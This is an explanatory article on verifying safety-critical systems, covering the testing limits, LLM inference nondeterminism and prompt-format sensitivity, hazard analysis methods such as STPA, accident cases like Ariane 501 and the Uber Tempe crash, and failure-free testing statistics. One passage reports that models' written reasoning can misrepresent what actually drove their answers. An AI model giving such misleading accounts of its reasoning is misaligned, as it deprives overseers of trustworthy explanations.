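# Testing and verifying safety-critical systems whose failures cannot be foreseen

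## What it means to verify a system whose failures cannot be foreseen

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or do comparable damage. Flight-control software is the standard example, and newer ones include driverless cars and weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Before such a system goes into use, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough, mostly by testing it and reasoning about its design. Both methods work best when engineers know what they are looking for, which makes unforeseen failures hard to rule out.

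"Failure" here means behaviour that causes or risks harm the system's makers did not intend. A system can fail even if no part breaks and it meets every written requirement. For example, a driverless car that brakes hard for a picture of a child on the back of a bus has failed, even if every sensor and line of code worked as designed. A failure is unanticipated if its kind was not on the list of hazards when the authorities approved the system.

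A specification states what a system must and must not do, and under which conditions. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification; *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar informal definition. Validation means showing that the specification is right for the system's use and surroundings. A system can easily meet a specification that is flawed. The paper gives an illustrative requirement that a car which sees a pedestrian must stop at least ten feet away. A car that never sees pedestrians meets this requirement, because the condition never applies, and a verifier would have to pass it. Finding this flaw in the requirement is part of validation.

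Autonomous systems make both tasks harder. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, ask how engineers can assure customers and regulators that a system will behave safely when it will meet many conditions nobody has yet thought of. They chose a modest example, a robot that parks cars, and ask whether it would notice a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under the next vehicle, and what it would do if somebody ran after it, shouting. They trace the difficulty to the designers' limited control over the surroundings, the appearance of new objects and events, and the exponential number of ways in which known conditions combine. They also argue that much of the problem would remain even if researchers solved every open question in machine learning. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still call the assurance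 of such systems unresolved.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can turn this difficulty into an argument that nobody can verify such systems at all.

1. Nobody should use a safety-critical system without evidence that its dangerous failures are rare.
2. Tests give evidence only about the situations that testers tried.
3. Proofs give evidence only about the properties that somebody specified.
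4. Unanticipated failures lie outside both the tested situations and the specified properties.
5. So no test or proof gives evidence that unanticipated failures are rare.
6. So nobody can verify the system.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Premise 2 is true of tests that engineers pick by hand, but not of tests they draw at random from the operational profile, meaning the situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. A pollster who questions a thousand randomly chosen voters learns something about the voters she didn't question. Similarly, testers who randomly sample a car's real driving conditions learn how often it fails in those conditions, including from causes nobody has identified. How much they learn depends on how many hours they test. The sample must also come from the right profile, a requirement that is hard to meet when the world keeps changing.

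Premise 3 is true but incomplete, because a single specified property can cover causes that nobody thought of. For example, a proof that a robot arm never exceeds a certain speed holds whatever prompted the movement. However, the proof is often about a model of the arm rather than the arm itself. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot gripper for removing debris from orbit, where requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

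Premise 4 conflates being absent from the hazard list with being absent from the tests. A test drive can reveal a failure that nobody listed. Step 6 also uses "verify" loosely. In the strict sense, a system that meets its specification has passed verification, even if it later kills someone in a way the specification never mentioned. The argument casts doubt on validation, and therefore on the broader judgement that the system is safe enough. That is still a serious problem, and how serious depends on what "cannot" means in "cannot be foreseen".

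It could mean *impossible in principle*, meaning that no amount of evidence could bear on unanticipated failures. This is false, because random sampling provides such evidence. No finite body of evidence can rule out a failure in circumstances that have never occurred, so if verification required certainty, nobody could verify even a bridge. Premise 1 requires only that failures be rare.

Saying that a system cannot be verified could mean that verification is impossible in practice, because suitable evidence could exist but would cost too much or take too long to collect. Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement of less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous driving by one car, and they point out that collecting the data on real roads means putting unverified cars there for a long time. They would break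 the requirement down into requirements on the sensors, controls and other parts, as engineers do for conventional systems, but they concede that this method has to change for machines that interpret scenes and plan their own actions.

"Impossible" could also mean *impossible at the failure rate demanded*. A small test fleet may be able to show that a system has less than one dangerous failure in a thousand hours, but may be unable to show ultrareliability, a failure rate below one in ten million hours. On this reading, nobody can say whether a system can be verified until someone specifies a rate and the conditions under which it must hold. This is the most useful reading for the person who has to sign the approval, because it turns a dispute about principle into one about quantities.

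### Why nobody can try everything

Testing every case is impractical even for very simple machines. A controller with 100 on/off inputs has 2<sup>100</sup> input combinations, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years. A million test machines working in parallel would still need 40 million years. If the controller's behaviour also depends on its last ten readings, the number of cases rises to 2<sup>1000</sup>, roughly 10<sup>301</sup>. These numbers apply even to a short, hand-written program that involves no randomness or machine learning.

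The count rules out exhaustive testing, but not verification. Suppose engineers can establish, by reading the program, that the inputs fall into ten groups of ten and that no group affects what the program does with any other. Then ten times 2<sup>10</sup>, or 10,240 tests, cover every case. So few tests are enough only because the engineers know the program's structure. A learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand, can rarely be divided this way, because in a typical neural network every input can influence every output.

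### Deterministic, predictable and explainable

People who ask for a "deterministic" system often want one that is predictable or explainable. A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. It is predictable if people can say in advance, well enough for the decision at hand, what it will do. Lawyers are also asking about predictability when they ask whether a commander can foresee the effects of a weapon. A system is explainable if people can say, before or after the event, why it did what it did. Others use such terms more loosely, and Farrell and colleagues observe that researchers have no universally accepted definitions of explainability, transparency and related terms.

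Mathematically, a trained neural network is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. It gives the same picture the same label every time, provided the arithmetic runs in the same order. Yet often the only way to find out how it will label a new picture is to run it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) documents an extreme case in GPT-2 Small, an early and small language model. Replacing one object phrase with another in the test sentences changed the model's accuracy by 85 percentage points. The researchers then traced the change to particular features inside the network, so surprises like this can sometimes be explained afterwards.

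A system can use randomness and still allow very good prediction. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for checking whether a large number is prime, picks a random number and uses it in an arithmetic check. A prime always passes. A composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible picks, so after 20 independent picks the chance of mistaking a composite for a prime is at most 1 in 4<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a trillion. Nobody knows which picks the next run will make, but the error bound holds for every composite number, however the user chose it. This guarantee is far stronger than anyone can usually give for a deterministic network. It is possible because the test's designers control the source of the randomness, whereas a car's designers do not control the traffic it will meet.

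People can also explain a failure that they did not predict. Suppose a parking robot hits an attendant. The recordings show that a newly polished floor reflected the ceiling, so the distance sensor measured the distance to the ceiling and reported free space ahead. Investigators might work this out in an afternoon, although nobody at the manufacturer had ever thought about floor polish. Conversely, doctors could predict that aspirin would relieve a headache some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it does so.

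### Why a language model can answer the same prompt differently

Language models are the best-measured example of how little we can conclude from a system being deterministic. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every candidate token, and the software normally picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. Users can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the top-scoring token. The same prompt should then produce exactly the same output, but on ordinary servers it often does not.

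In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave the now standard explanation of why a language model can produce different texts from the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up the numbers for each request. This slightly shifts the scores of the candidates for the next token. If two candidates are nearly tied, the shift can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from that token on.

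Researchers gave the large open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". When the researchers made the order of additions in the model's computation independent of the batch of requests being processed together, all 1,000 responses were identical.

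Given the same set of requests, the server as a whole returns the same answers, but a single customer cannot see or control what the others send. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, checked this on a small model. Moving from a batch of one to a batch of 32 changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, all of them near-ties. Repeating the run with a batch of one changed none. The effect also depended on text length. With texts of 512 tokens, batching made no difference at any batch size they tried, but with 384 tokens and a batch of eight, it changed the scores at more than half of the steps. A laboratory that tested only the longer texts would therefore have overstated how repeatable the results would be for its customers.

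The variation can be removed, but this slows the software down. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the better version of the repeatable software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of a widely used serving program adopted and extended the method, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a "tractable engineering problem". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can also alter the answers, so repeatability has to be maintained.

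A thousand identical texts about Feynman show what the model writes in reply to that one prompt, but very little about what it would write if the prompt differed by a comma. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a multiple-choice exam. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst scores was 18 to 29 percentage points for three open models and 46 for GPT-4o, a commercial model. Averaging over many questions smooths out most random variation, so differences this large come from the character itself.

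Some models are much less sensitive to formatting. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) compared five ways of formatting the same questions and found an average gap of 76 points for one model and only 2.4 for another. Much of the drop in scores came from answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. This is a different fault from not knowing the answer, though it may be no less dangerous in a machine that passes commands to other machines. Both studies used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The more lasting lesson is that testers had to measure this sensitivity for each model, because they could not have inferred it from the fact that a model is deterministic.

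Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible continuations of 20 tokens. They also consider agents, which are models that act through other software. A few different tokens can make the difference between an agent looking up a customer's order and escalating the case, and fixing the temperature does not stop a database from changing between two runs. They still recommend repeatable runs for regression tests and for replaying incidents. This is useful because a test that passed will pass again and an investigator can reproduce what went wrong.

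Repeatability does not show why a system gave its answer either. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites earlier experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which the written reasoning systematically misrepresented what had driven the answer. An investigator can therefore see the same answer and the same fluent justification every time and still not know what caused the answer.

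### Not anticipated, not anticipatable, not explained

"Unforeseen" covers several situations that call for different responses. Some failures were *not anticipated*, although someone could have anticipated them with the knowledge available at the time. The polished floor is an example because the manufacturer's engineers knew, or could have looked up, that shiny surfaces mislead optical sensors. Such a failure counts against the people who drew up the hazard list, and a more thorough search might have found it.

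Other failures *could not have been anticipated*, because their trigger did not exist or nobody understood it when the system was approved. For example, a car may mishandle electric scooters if its designers finished their work before scooters reached the streets. Harel and colleagues' new objects and events are triggers of this kind. More diligence before approval would not have helped. Limiting where the system operates, adding a mechanism that stops it when conditions look unfamiliar, or releasing it cautiously can help.

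The line between foreseeable and unforeseeable failures is less clear than the definitions suggest, because familiar conditions can combine in so many ways. Any engineer knows about low sun, temporary road signs and cyclists carrying ladders. Somebody could have thought of those three occurring together, but nobody could have thought of every such trio, let alone every set of ten. The fair question after an accident is therefore whether a reasonable search, at a reasonable cost, would have found this combination. Hindsight makes it look easier to find than it was.

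Failures that people *cannot explain afterwards* are a separate category, and they may even be statistically expected. A manufacturer can know that a vision system misses one sign in ten thousand and still be unable to say why it missed a particular one. If the rate is well established and low enough, the lack of an explanation may be acceptable when deciding whether to approve the system, but it is a bigger problem when repairing it. Engineers who do not know why a system failed can retrain it until it handles the recorded case correctly, but they cannot tell whether they have removed the cause or only fixed that case.

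## Listing what could go wrong, and why the list is incomplete

Assurance usually begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could do harm and decide what to do about each one. Much of the later work depends on this list, which omits any failure the engineers did not anticipate. Testers take cases from the list, designers add protections against the dangers on it, and the approving authority reads it to see what the makers have considered.

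### Starting from the parts that break

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and record how each part could fail, what would follow and how serious that would be. For example, a hydraulic valve in an aircraft's brakes could stick shut, leaving one wheel unable to brake. To build a fault tree, analysts start with a bad outcome, such as an aircraft that does not slow down after landing, and work backwards through its possible causes. They join the causes with AND and OR until they reach events whose probability they can estimate.

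Suppose an aircraft has two brake computers, either of which can stop it, and each fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both computers fail on one flight in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both computers, such as a bug in software they share, both fail on about one flight in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Analysts can include the shared cause in the fault tree only if they know about it.

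The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a failure-rate estimate that proved badly wrong. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had estimated that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

Their main objection to both methods is that accidents can happen when nothing breaks. In one of their examples, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. An engineer checking that aircraft part by part would have found no broken part to list.

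### STPA on an aircraft's brakes

As an alternative, Leveson and Thomas propose systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. In their handbook, they apply its four steps to an airliner's automatic wheel brakes.

In the first step, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent, here death, injury and damage to the aircraft. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. They don't list brake failure as a hazard because it is only one possible cause, and writing it down this early would lead them to focus on broken parts again. They can split the hazard into narrower ones, such as too little deceleration after landing, and turn each into a constraint.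 In this example, the constraint is that the aircraft must slow down at a stated rate within a stated number of seconds of touchdown.

In the second step, they draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands that people and components give and the information they get back. The crew switches on the brake control unit, which commands the hydraulic brakes. Sensors report how fast the wheels are turning and whether they carry any weight, and the unit uses this information to work out whether the aircraft has landed. Leveson and Thomas call a controller's stored picture of its surroundings its process model.

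In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which each command in the diagram could be unsafe. The command may be missing, as when the aircraft touches down and the unit does not brake. It may come when it should not, for example during take-off, when the aircraft is moving too fast to stop on the runway. It may come at the wrong time, such as several seconds after touchdown on a short runway. Or it may last too short or too long a time, as when the brakes release while the aircraft is still moving fast.

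In the fourth step, analysts look for reasons why each of these might happen. The unit might fail to brake after touchdown because a valve has stuck, which FMEA would also find. It might also leave the brakes off when every part is working, because it computes that the aircraft is still flying. This can happen if the wheels skim over a wet runway and barely turn, while a soft landing in a crosswind puts too little weight on them to trip the switches. Leveson and Thomas describe two accidents of this kind involving thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft by redirecting the engines' thrust. In one, in Moscow in 2012, the reversers of a Tupolev did not deploy because the weight switches had not activated. The pilots assumed that the reversers were working and increased engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

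Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the same chain of events in the Mars Polar Lander. Unfolding the landing legs made them vibrate, the sensors falsely signalled a touchdown, and the computer switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. Engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements.

STPA makes analysts ask questions that they might otherwise skip, but they still have to think of specific causes, such as a wet runway. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly because newcomers can get stuck at this step and partly to help reviewers find gaps in the list. Leveson and Thomas note that the STPA diagram also usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how fire would spread.

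The analysts also have to decide where the system ends. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars. They could not drive away at the port and brought the ferry system to a standstill. The company would have found this hazard only if its analysts had included ferries in the cars' surroundings.

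### Whether STPA finds more hazards

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They add that in some cases, analysts who did not know about a past accident found its cause only with STPA. This is a good way to test a method. However, they are promoting their own method, and their handbook gives no figures for how many analysts took part or how many scenarios each method produced.

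A 2019 comparison by Sulaman and colleagues was less one-sided. They applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision avoidance system for cars, and both methods found hazards of every type the researchers distinguished. FMEA found more component failures, and STPA found more software errors. This was a case study of a single system, so it cannot show which method is better in general. Hazard counts are also a poor measure, because one analyst may list as five hazards what another lists as one. An assessor would learn more from knowing which later failures each method had missed.

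Autonomous systems are harder to analyse with any of these methods. According to Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, two earlier expert workshops concluded that many existing methods are inadequate for such systems because the methods do not model hardware, software and people together. Systems that keep learning are even harder to analyse, since their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do next.

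### Ariane 501: the right program for another rocket

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time, with nobody on board. About 30 seconds after lift-off, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The following account comes from the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Ariane 5 had two identical units that measured its position and movement, one active and one on standby. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. It included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, keeping the routine running let the launch team restart a countdown quickly after a late interruption, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had no use for the routine in flight, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

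The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed well below this limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number became too large. The standby unit detected an error and shut down, as its specification required. The active unit, running the same program on the same data, did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that did not exist, and the air tore the rocket apart.

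The engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables whose conversion could overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%, reasoning that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against a trajectory, and the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

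The shutdown rule followed from a similar assumption. The Board traced the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. Switching to a healthy spare is sensible if a unit fails because a chip has burned out, but it doesn't help with a design error that both units share. In terms of the earlier fault tree, the analysts had treated two copies of one program as independent.

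A ground test that put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated signals for the planned flight would have exposed the fault. Engineers had intended to include the real units in the full-system simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the real trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events.

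*The Ariane Flight Failure* disputes the Board's conclusion that specification and design errors in the software caused the accident. It blames a failure to capture the requirements imposed by the new rocket and its environment. This correction is useful to an assessor because the program did what it was written to do, and reading the code more carefully would not have revealed how fast Ariane 5 would fly.

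### Aloha 243: a sound belief about metal

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore off. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft to her death. The pilots landed on Maui, and everybody else survived.

Boeing's engineers expected that the skin of a fuselage might crack. They divided it into small areas with reinforcing straps, so that a growing crack would turn when it reached a strap. A flap of skin would then open and let the air out gently. Calculation and testing supported this expectation for a single large crack in otherwise sound metal.

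This aircraft's metal was already weakened in many places. The aircraft was 19 years old and had made almost 90,000 flights, most of them short, and the cabin pressure had stretched the skin each time. Where sheets of skin overlapped, the glue between them had failed, leaving the rivets to carry the load. Small cracks then grew simultaneously from many neighbouring rivet holes. When they joined up, the tear ran past the straps.

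In 1989, American accident investigators mainly blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage. They also criticised the aviation authority for requiring inspections of only some of the joints that Boeing had proposed inspecting, and noted that the makers had known for years about problems with the glue. One passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but told nobody.

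### Tempe: a pedestrian who kept becoming something else

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that also investigated the Aloha accident, reconstructed what the car's software computed. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

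| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between still and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
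| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted where an object would go partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. As the woman walked steadily across the road for more than four seconds, the software repeatedly treated her as an object that had just appeared. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, but adds that the software might have predicted her crossing from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

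Other design decisions removed the remaining chances of avoiding the collision. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before it braked. It then braked hard only if this would avoid a collision entirely, and otherwise sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly braking could build up. Within these limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs a little over 40 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about two seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact would have been early enough. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, waited one second as designed, and sounded its alert with 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

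Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The last protection was a human operator, who was supposed to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber had recently cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The NTSB found that Uber had cameras that could have shown whether operators were paying attention, but seldom reviewed the recordings.

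People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians, and operator training covered these encounters. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. The simulation covered only this crash, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other road users whom the engineers had not considered.

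### Two theories of why accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot easily see, so small faults combine unexpectedly. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads straight to the next, with no slack for anyone to step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, cites Chernobyl and the losses of two space shuttles as catastrophes that occurred despite careful design, training and multiple backups.

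Ariane 501 fits this description well. A leftover routine, a shutdown rule and a diagnostic message were each harmless on Ariane 4, but together they destroyed Ariane 5 within seconds. The objection is that one feasible ground test would have prevented it, so this particular accident was not inevitable. Perrow's supporters can answer that his theory concerns whole classes of system. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board observed that reviews in a programme of this size deal successfully with thousands of problems. If there are 3,000 and reviewers catch 999 in every 1,000, three remain at launch. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any single accident can be preventable and still belong to a kind that is inevitable.

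The Tempe crash fits less well. The reset of the tracking history, the one-second delay and the disabling of Volvo's automatic emergency braking did interact, and events moved too fast for a distracted operator. But anyone could have foreseen, without understanding those interactions, that a test car on a city street would meet people crossing the road.

Perrow's theory does not explain Aloha 243, because a riveted metal skin is a simple structure and its failure involved no baffling combination of parts. In 2011 the sociologist John Downer used this accident to define "epistemic accidents", which happen because a belief about the technology proves false even though people had good reasons to hold it. Engineers can never test a structure under exactly the conditions it will meet in thirty years of service, so they have to judge which tests are similar enough. Some of these judgements will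 be wrong even if everybody is competent and honest. Downer expected such accidents to be more common in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience. They can recur until somebody corrects the belief, and correcting it makes later designs safer.

His account explains why nobody expected the roof to come off in one piece. It explains less well why the cracks were still there in 1988, when the trouble with the glue was already known and the airline was supposed to inspect for damage. Missing the cracks was a maintenance failure, unlike the mistaken belief about the straps, which was an epistemic error. The theory doesn't excuse the other two accidents either. Ariane's engineers believed that a variable had a large safety margin, but they already had the trajectory that would have shown otherwise. At Uber, the operators' training already included the relevant knowledge.

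Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply to Perrow that some groups run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations. The people they observed trained constantly, checked each other's work and treated small errors as warnings. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop operations if they see a danger. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that Perrow's explained the record better. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to support the high-reliability view, but Sagan found a long series of close calls, some of them caused by the safety measures themselves.

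The reply still has force against Uber, which had the opposite habits. Uber removed the second operator from its test cars, rarely checked on the remaining one, and let its engineers design for pedestrians who use crosswalks even though it trained its operators to expect some who don't. The reply has less force for a newly designed system, because its makers have nothing like the carrier crews' decades of experience of what goes wrong on a flight deck.

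### Which of the three could better analysis have caught?

Ariane 501 is the clearest case. Checking the seven variables against the planned trajectory would have been enough to reveal the problem, and the engineers had the data. FMEA might well have missed it, because an analyst who writes "unit shuts down" and then "standby takes over" has described a safe outcome. STPA would have prompted the more useful question of what could make the main computer command a violent turn when the rocket was on course. Even then, someone would have had to ask whether Ariane 4's assumptions held for Ariane 5.

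Better analysis could also have caught the danger at Tempe. Analysts would easily have identified "the car does not brake for a person in its path" as an unsafe command, and asking what could cause it should have led them to pedestrians outside crosswalks, whom the company already knew about. They might not have guessed how often the classification would change. But the design included the rule of discarding an object's history, and a reviewer could have asked what would happen if the classification changed even once.

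Better inspections could have found the cracks in the Aloha 243 aircraft, but a better hazard analysis in the 1960s would probably not have listed a roof tearing off along a line of rivets. The analysts would have consulted the same engineers and tests, and concluded that the fuselage's straps would stop the tear. STPA would have helped little, because its diagrams show commands and feedback and usually leave out how metal cracks. When everybody who could review the list shares the same false belief, a more thorough review will not expose it. Evidence against the belief has to come from inspecting old aircraft or testing worn fuselages until they fail.

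## How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

Random testing from the operational profile doesn't require a hazard list, because testers count unforeseen failures along with the rest. A false belief about straps and rivets can mislead everyone who reviews such a list without affecting that count. The main limit of this testing is time, since the rarer the failures, the longer testers must run a system before a failure-free record is meaningful evidence of safety.

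### The 3/r rule

Suppose a system fails on average r times per hour, and its chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has already run. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then e<sup>−rt</sup>. A system that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of passing a 1,000-hour test, so passing is weak evidence that a system fails less often than that. Passing a 3,000-hour test is much better evidence, because the same system would do so only 5% of the time.

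Testers who want 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below r per hour choose a test length t so that a system with failure rate r would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e<sup>−rt</sup> = 0.05 gives rt = ln 20, or about 3, so they need about 3/r hours without a failure. For 99% confidence they need about 4.6/r hours. If the system fails once during the test, 95% confidence requires 4.7/r hours in total, and if it fails twice, 6.3/r.

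| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for one unit running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Engineers face targets like the one in the last row. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) gives one failure in a billion flight hours as an example for aircraft control, and mentions a figure a thousand times stricter for some railway applications.

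"95% confidence" that the failure rate is below r means that a system with a failure rate of r would fail the test 19 times out of 20, which is different from a 95% probability that the tested system's failure rate is below r. To calculate that probability, assessors have to state what they believed about the failure rate before the test.

Some systems act only when something calls on them, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. For these the rule counts demands instead of hours. Littlewood calculates that, at 99% confidence, a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands needs about 4,600 demands without a failure, and a claim of one in 10,000 needs 46,000. Testers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. A missile programme that can afford only a few dozen live shots falls far short of both numbers.

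Computers can sometimes run these tests very quickly. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes automated tests of a control algorithm already in service, which ran at 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine needs less than eight minutes to run the 4.61 million cases that support a claim of one failure in a million at 99% confidence. But if the target is one failure in a million *hours* and the software has to run in real time, the same formula requires 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore thinks is barely plausible.

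### Why software that is simply right or wrong fails at random

Software has a failure rate even though it does not wear out as a valve does. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli explained why, while accepting that a program that gives the right output for some input and internal state will give it again ten years later.

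The randomness comes from the surroundings. A flight-control program's readings depend on the weather, the pilots and the load, and nobody knows when one will trigger a fault. Let p be the chance that an input triggers a failure, and K the number of inputs per hour. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>Kt</sup>, which is very close to 1 − e<sup>−Kpt</sup>. This is the earlier formula with r = Kp. A controller that takes ten readings a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if one in 36 million triggers a failure, the controller fails about once in 1,000 hours.

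The calculation assumes that p stays constant. Butler and Finelli point out that if p changes during a flight, say because landing is harder than cruising, testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage, which takes even more testing.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then asked how long it would take to test a system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Such a system fails on average once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours. One test unit would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure, ten units for 114,000 years and 10,000 units for 114 years. A single failure would still leave the estimate of the failure rate very uncertain. By the 3/r rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than required would take three times as long, with no failures. Butler and Finelli add that the equipment is so expensive that testers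 can seldom run more than ten units.

If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops from more than a million years to 16 months. This doesn't help with flight control, which needs ten or more inputs a second. Even for slow systems, the reduction may be smaller, because they tend to do more computing for each input and testers have to check every answer, which can take longer than producing it.

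Running several separately written programs and taking a vote of their outputs does not remove the difficulty, because experiments have found that such programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

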